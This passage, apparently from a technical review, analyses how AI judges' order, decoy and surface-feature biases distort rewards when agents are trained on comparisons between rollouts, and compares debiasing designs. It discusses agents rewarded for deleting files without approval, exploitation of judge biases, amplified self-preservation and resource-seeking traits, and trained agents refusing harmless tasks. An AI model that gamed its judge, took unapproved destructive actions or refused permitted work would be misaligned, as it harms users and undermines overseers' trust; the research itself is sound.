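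The average effect is smaller, because the decoy won't change every ranking. In the earlier worked example, an attraction effect raised A's share of the choices between A and B from 40% to 52%. If A and B always take the top two places, A's average advantage rises from 0.81 to 0.91 and B's falls from 0.98 to 0.88, so training now favours A over B, but only narrowly. A swap between second and third place would matter more, because the advantage of the run that drops would change from +0.45 to −0.45, and training would discourage its behaviour instead of encouraging it.

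Ranks also discard how much better one trajectory is than another, so a judge's mistake about a trivial difference can affect training as much as a correct verdict about a disaster. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* gives the example of an action that gains 1 point nine times in ten and loses 20 the tenth time. It loses 1.1 points on average but beats doing nothing in 90% of comparisons, so training on comparisons favours it. Deleting files without asking could have the same pattern, saving a little time in most runs and destroying something important in a few.

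### Systems that train on comparisons between rollouts

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips and do online research. Their judge scores two trajectories at a time, including the reasoning and tool calls, then scores them again in the opposite order. Adding the two sets of scores cancels any constant bonus for being shown first or second. To reduce the number of comparisons, they tried five tournament formats with groups of eight rollouts. The table gives each trained agent's win rate against reference trajectories on travel tasks.

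| Format | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | none | 16.4% |
| Every rollout against one anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system, pairing rollouts with equal records | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Single elimination, seeded | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

In the main experiment, the seeded format reached 41.8%, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with pointwise scores. The pointwise judge assessed only final answers, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of comparison alone.

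ArenaRL never puts three trajectories in one judge prompt, which rules out a classical decoy effect. A third rollout can still affect another rollout's advantage by changing the tournament seeding. Suppose B beats A and both beat every other rollout in a group of four. If A and B meet in the final, A comes second and its advantage is +0.45. If another rollout changes the seeding so that they meet in the first round, A comes third at best, with an advantage of −0.45, even though the judge's verdict on every pair is the same.

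The seeding is supposed to prevent such early meetings. It compares each rollout with an anchor, which the agent produces by always choosing its most likely next token. The anchor therefore reflects the agent's usual habits, which creates a different risk. If the agent often deletes files, the anchor may resemble D, which A beats more reliably than B does.

The risk is greater when comparisons with one rollout determine the final reward. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a method that picks a random rollout as the pivot and compares every other rollout with it in both orders. With the win rates from the earlier example of summed wins, if D is the pivot, A beats it 98% of the time and B beats it only 70% of the time, so A gets the higher reward even though the judge prefers B to A. Judging both orders doesn't help, because the problem comes from the choice of pivot.

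*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the same seeded tournament, but its judge also identifies the steps that contributed most to a win, and training can double the advantage of those steps. The system also extracts general strategies from comparisons involving the overall winner, stores them in a shared memory, and adds relevant ones to the agent's prompt on later tasks.

A wrong verdict could therefore spread further. If the judge wrongly ranked A first and named the deletion as a decisive step, the deletion's advantage could rise from 1.34 to 2.68. Advice to delete unneeded files might then appear in the prompts for unrelated tasks. The system stops using strategies that prove unhelpful, but the same judge decides which ones helped.

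*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shuffles eight reports by a research agent, splits them into groups of two or four, and puts each group in its own prompt. The winners advance, and the whole tournament repeats up to eight times. Groups of four make decoy effects possible, but any three particular reports share a first-round group in only one shuffle out of seven. A given decoy should therefore have less influence than in a prompt that always contains all eight.

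The results do not show whether decoys mattered. The best score on a benchmark of research reports was 55.1 with groups of four and 55.0 with pairs. With groups of four, the scores for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 repeats were 53.1, 53.6, 46.0, 50.3 and 55.1. More repeats should reduce noise in the rewards, so this irregular pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs were larger than any effect of using groups of four instead of pairs. The same model, Qwen2.5-72B, supplied both the rewards and the benchmark scores, so an agent could have scored higher by learning to exploit the judge's biases.

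In *JoyInside-VLM-Agent*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the setting most open to a decoy effect. They train agents that control robots and smart devices, and each judge ranks all eight rollouts in one prompt, with ties allowed. The combined ranking makes up 30% of the reward before penalties, and moving up one place adds 0.03 to a total that can reach 1. This small change could still decide the direction of the update when the other scores are nearly equal.

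Under the criteria, judges must also look for repetition across rollouts, so a trajectory's rank is meant to depend on the others in its group. Li and colleagues acknowledge that combining several judges can preserve errors they share. They don't mention shuffling in their description of the ranking step. Order may matter less in groupwise ranking than in pairwise comparison, at least for some judges. When judges ranked five answers in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the answer in each slot ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the even share of 20%.

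### A possible feedback loop

The agent in training generates every rollout in a group, including the decoys. How often decoys appear will change as the agent learns, which could create a feedback loop. This loop is an inference, and nobody seems to have observed it.

Suppose the agent produces A 80% of the time and D 20% of the time when it works fast, and B when it works carefully. In a group of eight rollouts with at least one A and one B, the other six include a D in 26% of groups if the agent works fast in a quarter of its runs, 47% if it does so in half, and 62% if it does so in three-quarters. An attraction effect would therefore favor fast work more as the agent did more of it.

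Training also discourages D, because D ranks low. The loop would end if the agent could learn to avoid D while still producing A. But if D is what happens when the fast habit goes wrong, the agent will keep producing decoys for as long as it has that habit. Careful work also fails sometimes, as when a run finishes 60% of the task with no deletions, and these failures would help B. An attraction effect would therefore tend to reinforce whichever habit was already common, because that habit would produce more decoys. A similarity effect would do the opposite, because near-copies of the common behaviour would split the judge's support.

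A developer could not detect the loop from the reward curve, because without ties, rank rewards average 0.5 in every group however the agent behaves. Yang and colleagues warn that their tournament reward can't show whether training has converged, because the set of rollouts being compared keeps changing. The developer would need a measure other than the reward, such as the number of unapproved deletions per run.

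### Training experiments with imperfect judges

Three experiments show that quirks in a judge's comparisons can reach a trained model, though none used agents that work with files or browsers. In the first, *Ordinal Credit Assignment* required the spacecraft in LunarLander to finish on the left half of the pad, a requirement the usual reward ignores. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite read a written description of the goal and ranked descriptions of the runs every 20 steps. Before training, it picked the left landing in 98% of comparisons between a left and a right landing.

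In the first attempt, the spacecraft still crashed every time by the end of all five training runs. Early in training, almost every comparison was between two crashes, and the descriptions didn't give the spacecraft's speed or say whether its legs were touching the ground, so a gentle crash that was almost a landing looked much the same to the judge as a violent one. With those details added, 99% of the flights that didn't crash ended on the left, compared with 52% under the usual reward. But only 27% of all flights landed, with wide variation between runs, compared with 92% when the comparisons had no errors. The judge was still close to guessing when two crashes were similarly severe.

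The agent thus learned both the behavior the judge clearly preferred and behavior that resulted from the judge's blind spots. The pre-training test did not reveal the problem because it used good landings, which the untrained agent hardly ever produced. A developer who checks a judge for decoy effects only on competent trajectories could make the same mistake.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied what happens when an unwanted trait is correlated with quality. They prepared a chatbot whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each prompt, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers formed a training pair. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word 79% of the time, so it didn't favour the word itself.

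Training the chatbot with a reward model and training it directly on the pairs both raised the share of answers containing the word "nevertheless" from 19% to nearly 100%. In 41% of the pairs, only the winning answer contained the word, while in 0.1% only the losing answer did. The reward model then preferred the version with the word in 77% of new pairs with similar content. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers also amplified more worrying traits, including self-preservation and requests for resources. Traits were not amplified when they were unrelated to quality.

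A decoy effect could create such a link between winning and an unwanted behaviour. If decoys often put A first, the winning side of the training pairs would contain more deletions, and a reward model might learn to favour deletion. Using only the top and bottom answers makes each error matter more, because a swap at the top replaces B with A in the training data. But Hahm and colleagues deliberately built a very strong link into their model. A decoy that raises A's share from 40% to 52% would create a much weaker one, and their results don't show how far training would amplify it.

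The third experiment, in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), comes closest to testing decoys in training. It studied AI image judges that could pick a different winner when a worse image in the group changed. The researchers then trained an image generator with GRPO, using several kinds of reward. When the reward counted pairwise wins, the trained generator's win rate against the untrained one was 11.4 percentage points higher than when the reward came from ranking the whole group. It was also 6.0 points higher than with Tournament-GRPO and 4.6 points higher than with what appears to be an averaged version of the group ranking.

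This makes it plausible that sensitivity to weak candidates harms training. It doesn't isolate the effect, because the rewards also differ in how noisy they are, and averaging seems to have closed much of the gap. Counting wins protects against decoys that lose to every other rollout, because replacing one such decoy with another leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. It would not fully protect against D, which sometimes beats B.

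### What a test of the whole chain would need

Agarwal and colleagues provide the closest case with agents and the clearest example of training agents for safety on an AI judge's preferences. They measured the judge's position bias, randomized the order, and tested the trained agents on harmful tasks. They state that the agent inherits the judge's preferences, including the position bias. "Inherits" is probably too strong for position bias, because random order makes the agent's reward noisier and leaves the agent no slot to prefer. Agarwal and colleagues did not train a comparison agent on verdicts from both orders, so the effect of that noise on safety is unknown.

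Their results varied so much between repeated runs that such a comparison would probably need many of them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B six times with identical settings and tested it on AgentHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks with harmless counterparts. The harm score was 0.18 before training and ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 afterwards. The trained agents refused between 8% and 31% of the harmless tasks. An agent trained with a different judge, Kimi-K2, refused 24% of them, compared with 11% for one of the agents trained with GPT-4o, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. Given the spread in harm scores, a researcher would need about 18 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the score.

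A direct test for order effects would compare random order with an order that depends on behaviour, such as always showing the rollout with more deletions first. To test for decoy effects, the researcher could add a decoy to the judge's prompt but leave it out of the training update, so it could affect the agent only by changing the other rollouts' ranks. The control would instead add an equally poor rollout that was clearly worse than both main options. These four conditions would take 72 training runs, with 18 for each.

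## Which changes to the judging procedure help, and at what cost?

Judging every pair in both orders removes most of the order effect but doubles the number of calls to the judge. Scoring each trajectory alone rules out decoy effects, and also cycles if the scores are stable, but it often makes it harder for the judge to tell two fairly good runs apart. Panels of judges and warnings in the prompt have helped much less. Almost all of this evidence comes from judging text, and nobody appears to have tested any of these designs against a decoy among trajectories.

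### Judging both orders

In the additive model, trajectory A beats B with log-odds of d + b when A comes first and d − b when it comes second, where d is A's true advantage and b is the slot bias. How a developer combines the results from the two orders affects what a model learns in training.

Averaging the log-odds recovers the true advantage exactly:

[(d + b) + (d − b)] / 2 = d

The bias can differ from pair to pair, as it did in the experiments by Yin and colleagues, but it must be the same in both orders of any one pair.

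Averaging the probabilities from the two orders is less exact. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a study of judges that return probabilities, uses this method and describes it as removing position bias "by construction". Neither option benefits from its position, and the better one still ends up above 50%. But the average is too close to 50%, for the same reason that a reward model trained on shuffled pairs learns score gaps that are too small. Counting a disagreement between the two orders as a tie, worth half a point to each side, has the same effect on average.

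Another method keeps only the pairs in which the same trajectory wins in both orders. If the two calls are independent, A's odds among the remaining pairs are

P(A wins both) / P(B wins both) = e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d)

One change is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders and keep only the pairs where it picks the same trajectory twice. If the two verdicts are independent, the slot bias b cancels, and the log-odds of picking the better trajectory rise from d, its true advantage, to 2d. The share of pairs kept is cosh(d) / (cosh(b) + cosh(d)). The table shows the results for d = 1.

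| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 3 | b = 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from averaged log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap from averaged probabilities | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Gap from consistent pairs only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of pairs kept by the last method | 61% | 50% | 13% | 3% |

These biases are realistic, since the estimates by Zhang and colleagues were about 1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

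When gaps shrink unevenly, a judge can look inconsistent once a developer combines several pairs. Suppose b = 3, A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1. Averaging the probabilities gives a gap of 0.20 for each of these pairs and 0.54 for A against C. The product rule requires 0.40 for A against C, so it appears to break even though the judge's underlying preferences obey it. Doubling every gap would preserve the rule, and GRPO would cancel the doubling when it divides by the standard deviation.

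Keeping only consistent pairs discards hard comparisons most often. With b = 3, it keeps 73% of pairs when d = 4, but only 10% when the better option would win 60% of unbiased comparisons, as B does against A in the file-tidying example. The training data would then contain few comparisons about how to weigh a deletion against progress.

Averaging log-odds avoids this, but the developer needs the judge's probabilities, and a judge that writes an analysis first tends to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. The log-odds for 99% and 99.99% differ by 4.6, so a tiny change in probability in one order can outweigh the result from the other order. Averaging also assumes that the additive model holds. If a judge instead picked the first trajectory regardless of content in half its calls, averaging would turn a true log-odds gap of 1 into 0.66.

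Two calls in opposite orders are at least as informative as two calls in random order. With d = 1 and b = 3, the average verdict from opposite orders has about a quarter of the variance. With no slot bias the variances are equal, so a developer whose judge is nearly unbiased might do better to use the second call on a new pair.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that leaving the order unbalanced can introduce a bias 1.23 times the median difference that an evaluation is trying to detect. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament that always put the earlier-listed answer in the first slot. On prompts with four answers, each list position should have won about 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the last answer 44.6% of the time, and Nemotron 30B chose the first 67.5% of the time.

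Recent judges seem to lose fewer pairs this way. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. The models gave the same verdict, either a winner or a tie, in both orders for 78.5% (GPT-6 Luna) to 89.4% (Claude Opus 5.5) of pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 83.0%, although it had flipped on 80% of the SummEval pairs. Han and Kim asked for a short justification before the verdict, while Zhang and colleagues asked for a single letter, and the two studies used different texts.

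### Training on order-consistent pairs

Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, trained a small Chinese language model to write short essays that sound less like AI, using only pairs that passed the swap test. Two instances of the judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, read each pair in opposite orders and agreed on 307 of 382 pairs. After training on 89 of these, the model won 18, lost 2 and tied 4 comparisons with its untrained version on new prompts, a score of 0.833 with ties counted as half a win.

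Qian then trained on 240 consistent pairs, and the essays shrank to a median of 75 characters, though the prompt asked for about 300. The judge had preferred the shorter text in 68% of the consistent pairs. Swapping the order can't reveal this preference, because the shorter text is shorter in both positions. Limiting the difference in length to 30 characters did not solve the problem. Adding a term that rewarded the model for reproducing the preferred texts recovered some of the length, and the score was then 0.771.

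The experiment has no comparison model trained on all 382 pairs, so it doesn't measure how much the filter helped. The same judge also supplied the final scores. But the collapse shows how a preference that survives the swap test can dominate training. In the file-tidying example, an attraction effect caused by a third trajectory could also survive the test, because changing the order would leave the decoy in the prompt.

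### Letting the judge declare a tie

In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, allowing ties worked better when the judge first wrote an analysis of each summary. A tie option gives the judge an alternative to picking by position when it can't separate two summaries, but on its own it often increased total disagreement between the two orders. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the article placed last, verdicts differed between the two orders on 82% of criterion-level judgments with neither change, 61% with ties alone, 63% with the analysis alone and 36% with both. Across all judges and layouts, the combination reduced disagreement by 44 to 65%.

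Much of this consistency came from ties. With both changes, the judges declared a tie in both orders for 51 to 67% of pairs and picked the same winner in both orders for only 9 to 29%. With the analysis but no tie option, they picked the same winner for 37 to 73%. Zarei and colleagues had no human labels, so their results don't show how many of the ties were correct.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) addressed that question for a different bias, judges' preference for answers decorated with citations and source labels. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 picked the decorated one 86% of the time on one set of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so about half the time. Increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations removed the preference.

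The researchers then tested the judges on 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the decorated one left out a step of the supporting argument. Two people independently preferred the complete, undecorated answer in 91 of the pairs. Under a fairly strict prompt that put correctness first, Claude chose the complete answer in 71.5% of judgments and DeepSeek in 79.0%, and both called the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, both rates fell to between 11 and 15%, and GPT-5.5's fell to 2%. The judges still recognised plainly wrong answers at least 93% of the time, so a test with only obvious errors would have missed this drop.

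Some ties were appropriate, since people also mostly saw no clear winner in a separate set of pairs that differed only slightly. A developer therefore has to test a tie option on three kinds of pair: trajectories that are equally good, trajectories with an obvious difference, and trajectories with a small difference that people agree on. A pair could easily be of the last kind if one run is excellent except for a single unapproved deletion. If the judge calls that pair a tie, it provides no training signal.

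Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost distinctions by splitting the judging into two calls. The first rewrote the answers as plain records of their conclusions, reasoning and missing support, and the second compared the records. The judges then chose the better answer in 96.5 to 100% of cases. This cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, or roughly $20 per 1,000 comparisons at GPT-5.5's prices. Because the first call identified missing support, it may have done much of the judging itself.

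### Scoring one trajectory at a time

Besides keeping decoys out of the judge's view, pointwise scoring offers some protection against superficial features.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four open models as judges, both comparing chatbot answers directly and scoring them separately. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases with direct comparison, even though the researchers combined results from both answer orders, and in only 9% with separate scoring.

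A judge that noticed very little would also rarely flip, so this result alone doesn't show that separate scores are better. More evidence comes from a second experiment, in which answers that broke a formatting instruction were made more assertive. Pairwise judges became much worse at choosing the answer that followed the instructions, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed. When answers were of equal quality, separate scores tied 85 to 93% of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of cases.

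In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found that which format works better depends on the answers being judged. They used 319 trick pairs, in which the worse answer looks polished but fails to do what the user asked, and 1,131 human judgments of ordinary chatbot answers. The table gives the judges' accuracy. In the "reviews first" columns, the judge assessed each answer in a separate call before comparing them.

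| Judge | Trick pairs: pointwise | Trick pairs: pairwise | Trick pairs: reviews first | Ordinary pairs: pointwise | Ordinary pairs: pairwise | Ordinary pairs: reviews first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

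In every row, pointwise scoring did better on trick pairs and pairwise judging did better on ordinary pairs. The gap on trick pairs was only 2 points for GPT-4o, the strongest judge, so it may be smaller for current models. The pointwise judges gave whole-number scores, so ties probably account for part of the gap on ordinary pairs.

Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong pairwise verdict. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the worse answer but still chose that answer. So even if a judge's analysis lists the unapproved deletion, a developer can't assume that the deletion affected the verdict.

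### The case for comparison

Absolute scores are often too coarse for training. Gondara and colleagues had three judges score 15,406 chatbot answers in several formats. When the judges could only accept or reject an answer, two or more answers tied for the top score on 77 to 78% of prompts. A scale from 0 to 100 reduced this to 40 to 47%, but the judges used so few of its values that it was equivalent to a scale with only 7 to 12 equally used levels.

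Pointwise scores also often fail to separate trajectories on open-ended agent tasks. *QUEST* (2026), which describes a research agent, reports that pointwise scores were about 1, the maximum, in roughly half of cases. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang et al.) calls this problem "discrimination collapse" and uses a tournament because of it. If all eight rollouts in a group score 1, none has an advantage and the agent learns nothing from them.

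QUEST next compared each of its agent's reports with one by a stronger model, but the agent lost almost every time, which again left no useful signal. Comparing rollouts from the same agent avoids this mismatch, but it also produces the close calls in which the order the judge sees them matters most.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* gives a more general estimate of the difference between pointwise and pairwise judging. With pointwise scoring, reliability levelled off between 0.60 and 0.80, however many test items the researchers added. The lower bounds for two pairwise tests were 0.82 and 0.93. A better scoring template alone raised the pointwise limit from 0.62 to 0.80, so some of the advantage of pairwise judging may be due to poor templates in the pointwise tests.

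Separate scores record how much better one trajectory is than another, which a pairwise verdict does not. *RankJudge* (2026) had judges rate good and deliberately flawed conversations from 1 to 10. The average gap between the two was more than 4 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and less than 1 for the three weakest judges. A judge with such a small gap could still pick the better conversation in many pairwise tests while barely distinguishing a harmless mistake from a disastrous one.

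Asking about each option separately can also reduce accuracy. In a classification task, Rajput and colleagues found that accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower with separate yes/no questions than with one question that listed every label. Labels help to define each other, so seeing the full list is useful. An agent's run has more content to judge on its own than a label does, so the loss could be smaller.

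### Order effects inside a rubric

Pointwise scoring presents one trajectory at a time, but the judge still reads a list of possible scores and often a list of criteria. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated both lists for six open judges. With five score descriptions in balanced order, a judge unaffected by position would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last description 31% of the time and the first 12% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B leaned the other way.

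When a prompt asked for several scores at once, moving a criterion within the list also changed its average score by up to 0.8 on a five-point scale. A developer who lists safety last might therefore get different safety scores than one who lists it first.

Bias from rubric order is milder than a preference for one trajectory because every rollout is scored with the same rubric. If the bias shifted every score equally, it would disappear when GRPO subtracts the group mean, but the shift varies between answers. Averaging scores over ten balanced rubric orders, instead of using one fixed order, changed the top answer on 15 to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes probably came from breaking ties, since single whole-number scores often tie and averages rarely do.

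Averaging over a few different orders produced most of the benefit. Three orders achieved 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five achieved 87%. Repeating the same order ten times achieved only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

### Reviewing before comparing

The "reviews first" method of Jeong and colleagues is meant to combine the strengths of both formats. It greatly improved weak judges on trick pairs and kept most of the advantage of comparison on ordinary ones. The separate calls seem to explain the improvement. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trick pairs was 78% when it reviewed the two answers separately, but 69% when it wrote the same kind of review for both within a single prompt.

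Reviewing each trajectory takes one extra call, because the developer can reuse the review in every comparison. For a group of eight, that adds 8 calls to the 28 needed to compare every pair once. Podivilov and colleagues used the same idea for coding agents in AgentLens, where the average order effect was close to zero.

Reviewing each run separately could also help with decoys, because a reviewer that reads only A can't call its deletion minor by comparison with a run that made five deletions. However, the final judge still compares the runs, and reviews that list deletions and completion rates would give it the kind of numbers that produced attraction effects in experiments with products. A test is needed to tell which influence is stronger.

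### Randomising the menu

Shuffling the order of a groupwise prompt spreads the slot bias evenly but keeps every decoy in the prompt. Randomly splitting the group into smaller menus helps more because it reduces a decoy's average effect. If a developer divides eight rollouts into groups of four, a given decoy appears in one-third of the menus that contain both A and B. The decoy in the earlier worked example moved the log-odds between A and B by 0.49, so the average shift across those menus would be about 0.16.

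This works badly if the agent often fails in the same way. With three similar decoys among the other six rollouts, 80% of the menus that contained A and B would also contain at least one of the three. Removing near-duplicates before judging might help more, but a developer would first have to decide which differences matter. Otherwise, a run that differs from another only by one deletion could be removed as a near-duplicate, even though it is the most important one to judge.

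Tripathi and colleagues give a rough idea of how often a judge's ranking of two answers depends on the third. They had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one and checked the order of the other two. The order reversed in 7 to 11% of cases when the replaced answer came last and in 14 to 17% when it came first. They did not repeat the rankings with the same three answers, so random variation could account for some of the reversals.

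### Panels of judges

A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, which had to say whether one sentence followed from another. If φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, k judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

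In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. Repeated calls to one model can provide even less, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes from the same Qwen3 model. Han and Kim found that two of their five judges matched the human ranking of nine chatbots more closely than the majority vote of all five did. Requiring two judges to agree filtered out many of the weakest judge's mistakes, but only 35% of the comparisons involving that judge still produced a conclusion.

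In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate how much to trust each judge from its comparisons alone, and weighting the judges this way does better than a plain average. Judges with fewer cycles tend to get more weight. This could give a biased judge too much weight, since a judge that always prefers the longer trajectory also has no cycles. Kohli also tried weighted votes and found that they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

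A panel might still reduce order effects, because different judges can favour different slots. In the tests by Gondara and colleagues, DeepSeek and Qwen leaned towards the second slot and Nemotron towards the first. But a developer can cancel slot bias more reliably by swapping the order, and can give different panel members different orders at no extra cost. It is unknown whether judges share decoy effects, but their other errors are highly correlated, which is a reason to expect that they do.

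### Warnings in the prompt

An instruction to ignore an effect is very easy to add but usually changes little. In the rubric experiment, telling the judge to disregard the order of the scores left the bias at 99% of its original size. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it to 66%. In the formatting test, Tripathi and colleagues warned their judges about position and length, but the judges still favoured assertive and elaborate answers. Valkanova and Yordanov explained the attraction effect to their judges, which did not reliably remove it from hiring decisions.

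The instructions against citations are an exception, perhaps because a judge can identify and disregard a citation more easily than it can work out what it would have chosen without the third trajectory in the prompt. Those instructions also led judges to declare ties where there were real differences, so even a warning that works needs to be tested for side effects.

### Comparing the designs

Judging long trajectories takes more compute than the number of calls suggests. With rollouts of 6,500 tokens each, scoring eight separately requires reading about 52,000 tokens of logs, while comparing every pair in both orders requires reading about 728,000. The table gives the main trade-offs for a group of eight. Its entries on decoys are mostly inferred from how each design works.

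| Design | Order effects | Cycles | Decoy and similarity effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders, averaged log-odds | Removes an additive slot bias exactly | Removes those due to slot bias | Rules them out within a prompt; summed wins can bring them back | 56 calls; needs probabilities |
| Both orders, averaged probabilities | Keeps the right winner but shrinks gaps | Removes those due to slot bias | Same as above | 56 calls |
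| Both orders, consistent pairs only | Cancels the bias and doubles gaps if calls are independent | Removes many, but leaves stable trade-offs | Same as above | 56 calls; loses close pairs first |
| Tie option | Can increase disagreement unless the judge also writes an analysis | Can add ties that fit no ranking | Untested | Few extra calls; can hide real differences |
| Pointwise scores | No slots for trajectories, but rubric order matters | Rules them out if scores are fixed | Rules them out | 8 calls; many ties |
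| Separate reviews, then both orders | Swapping removes the slot bias; reviews may help | Untested | Untested | 64 calls |
| Random small menus | Average out over many shuffles | Combined ranks hide them | Weakens them unless decoys are common | 2 calls per shuffle with groups of four |
| Panel of judges | Cancel only if biases differ | Little evidence | Probably leaves shared effects | Multiplies calls by the number of judges |
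| Warning in the prompt | Almost no change in the rubric test | Untested | No reliable reduction | Almost free; can create ties |

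## Can the bias be estimated and corrected, or trained out of the judge?

A developer can estimate an AI judge's slot bias from its verdicts alone by having it compare the same two trajectories in both orders. But the developer can't use verdicts alone to distinguish a preference for length, or for any other fixed feature of a trajectory, from a judgment of quality. Correcting that kind of bias takes outside information, such as human labels. Training can make a judge less sensitive to surface features or less prone to cycles, but a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

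### What the verdicts can reveal

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, add a surface feature to the usual model of pairwise judging:

log-odds that the first option wins = (q₁ − q₂) + c(x₁ − x₂) + b

Here q is an option's true quality, and x is the feature's value, for example 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one. The number c is how strongly the judge favours the feature, and b is the slot bias.

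Suppose that, once slot bias is removed, a judge picks a run with a long final report over a run with a short one 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1. The run with the long report could be better by 1, with a judge that ignores length (c = 0). The runs could be equally good, with c = 1. Or the run with the long report could be worse by 1, with c = 2. All three explanations predict the same verdicts. Comparing more trajectories doesn't help, because each one adds its own unknown quality. In general, adding δx to every option's quality q and subtracting δ from c leaves every prediction unchanged, so the verdicts determine only the slot bias b and each option's apparent quality, q + cx.

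Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts. They fixed c at different values and refitted everything else, and the model fitted exactly as well each time. Having 26 times as many comparisons did not change this result.

A developer can still get an estimate of c by adding an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to the feature. The software then treats as bias any part of apparent quality that correlates with the feature, such as length. In simulations, correcting for bias this way helped when quality and the feature were weakly correlated, but did harm once the correlation passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. On SummEval, where people tend to rate longer summaries higher, the method found 43% of the best summaries after correcting for length, down from 52%. Correcting for length could also penalise a careful agent whose logs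 are longer because it checks more files before moving them.

### Evidence from fifteen judges

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on sets of 30 answers to factual questions, which they built from true and false statements. They added empty but authoritative-sounding clauses to some answers, independently of how many statements were true. Five answers in each set were fully correct, and they counted how many of these ended up in the top five. The table shows results for six of the fifteen judges.

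| Judge | Taste for elaboration (c) | Favoured slot, and its win rate between equal answers | Best answers found, uncorrected | Best answers found, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.78 | First, 59% | 50% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-chat | +1.00 | Second, 92% | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | Second, 70% | 56% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | First, 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | First, 80% | 100% | 100% |
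| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | First, 51% | 93% | 87% |

The correction helped five cheap judges by 20 to 32 percentage points and made almost no difference to the strongest ones, which already found every correct answer. The values of c depend on the assumption about quality, which was true here by construction, so they are useful mainly for comparing judges. Several judges had only one to three sets of answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 had one.

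The strongest judges had little bias toward elaboration but still had a clear position bias, which did no harm because the researchers collected verdicts in both orders. The cheap judges found 61% of the best answers with or without a majority vote over both orders, because swapping the order doesn't remove their bias toward elaboration.

But an estimate of b may not hold for another task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no slot bias here but strongly favoured the second summary in the SummEval test by Zhang and colleagues.

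### Supplying the missing information

Xu and colleagues offer two ways around the problem. The first is a test that uses a few trusted comparisons, made by people or a strong judge. The developer applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with the trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted comparisons, no harmful correction passed the test in 6,000 trials. The trials reused 60 sets of answers, so harmful corrections could still pass on as many as 6% of sets. Useful corrections passed only 34% of the time with ten trusted comparisons and 59% with forty.

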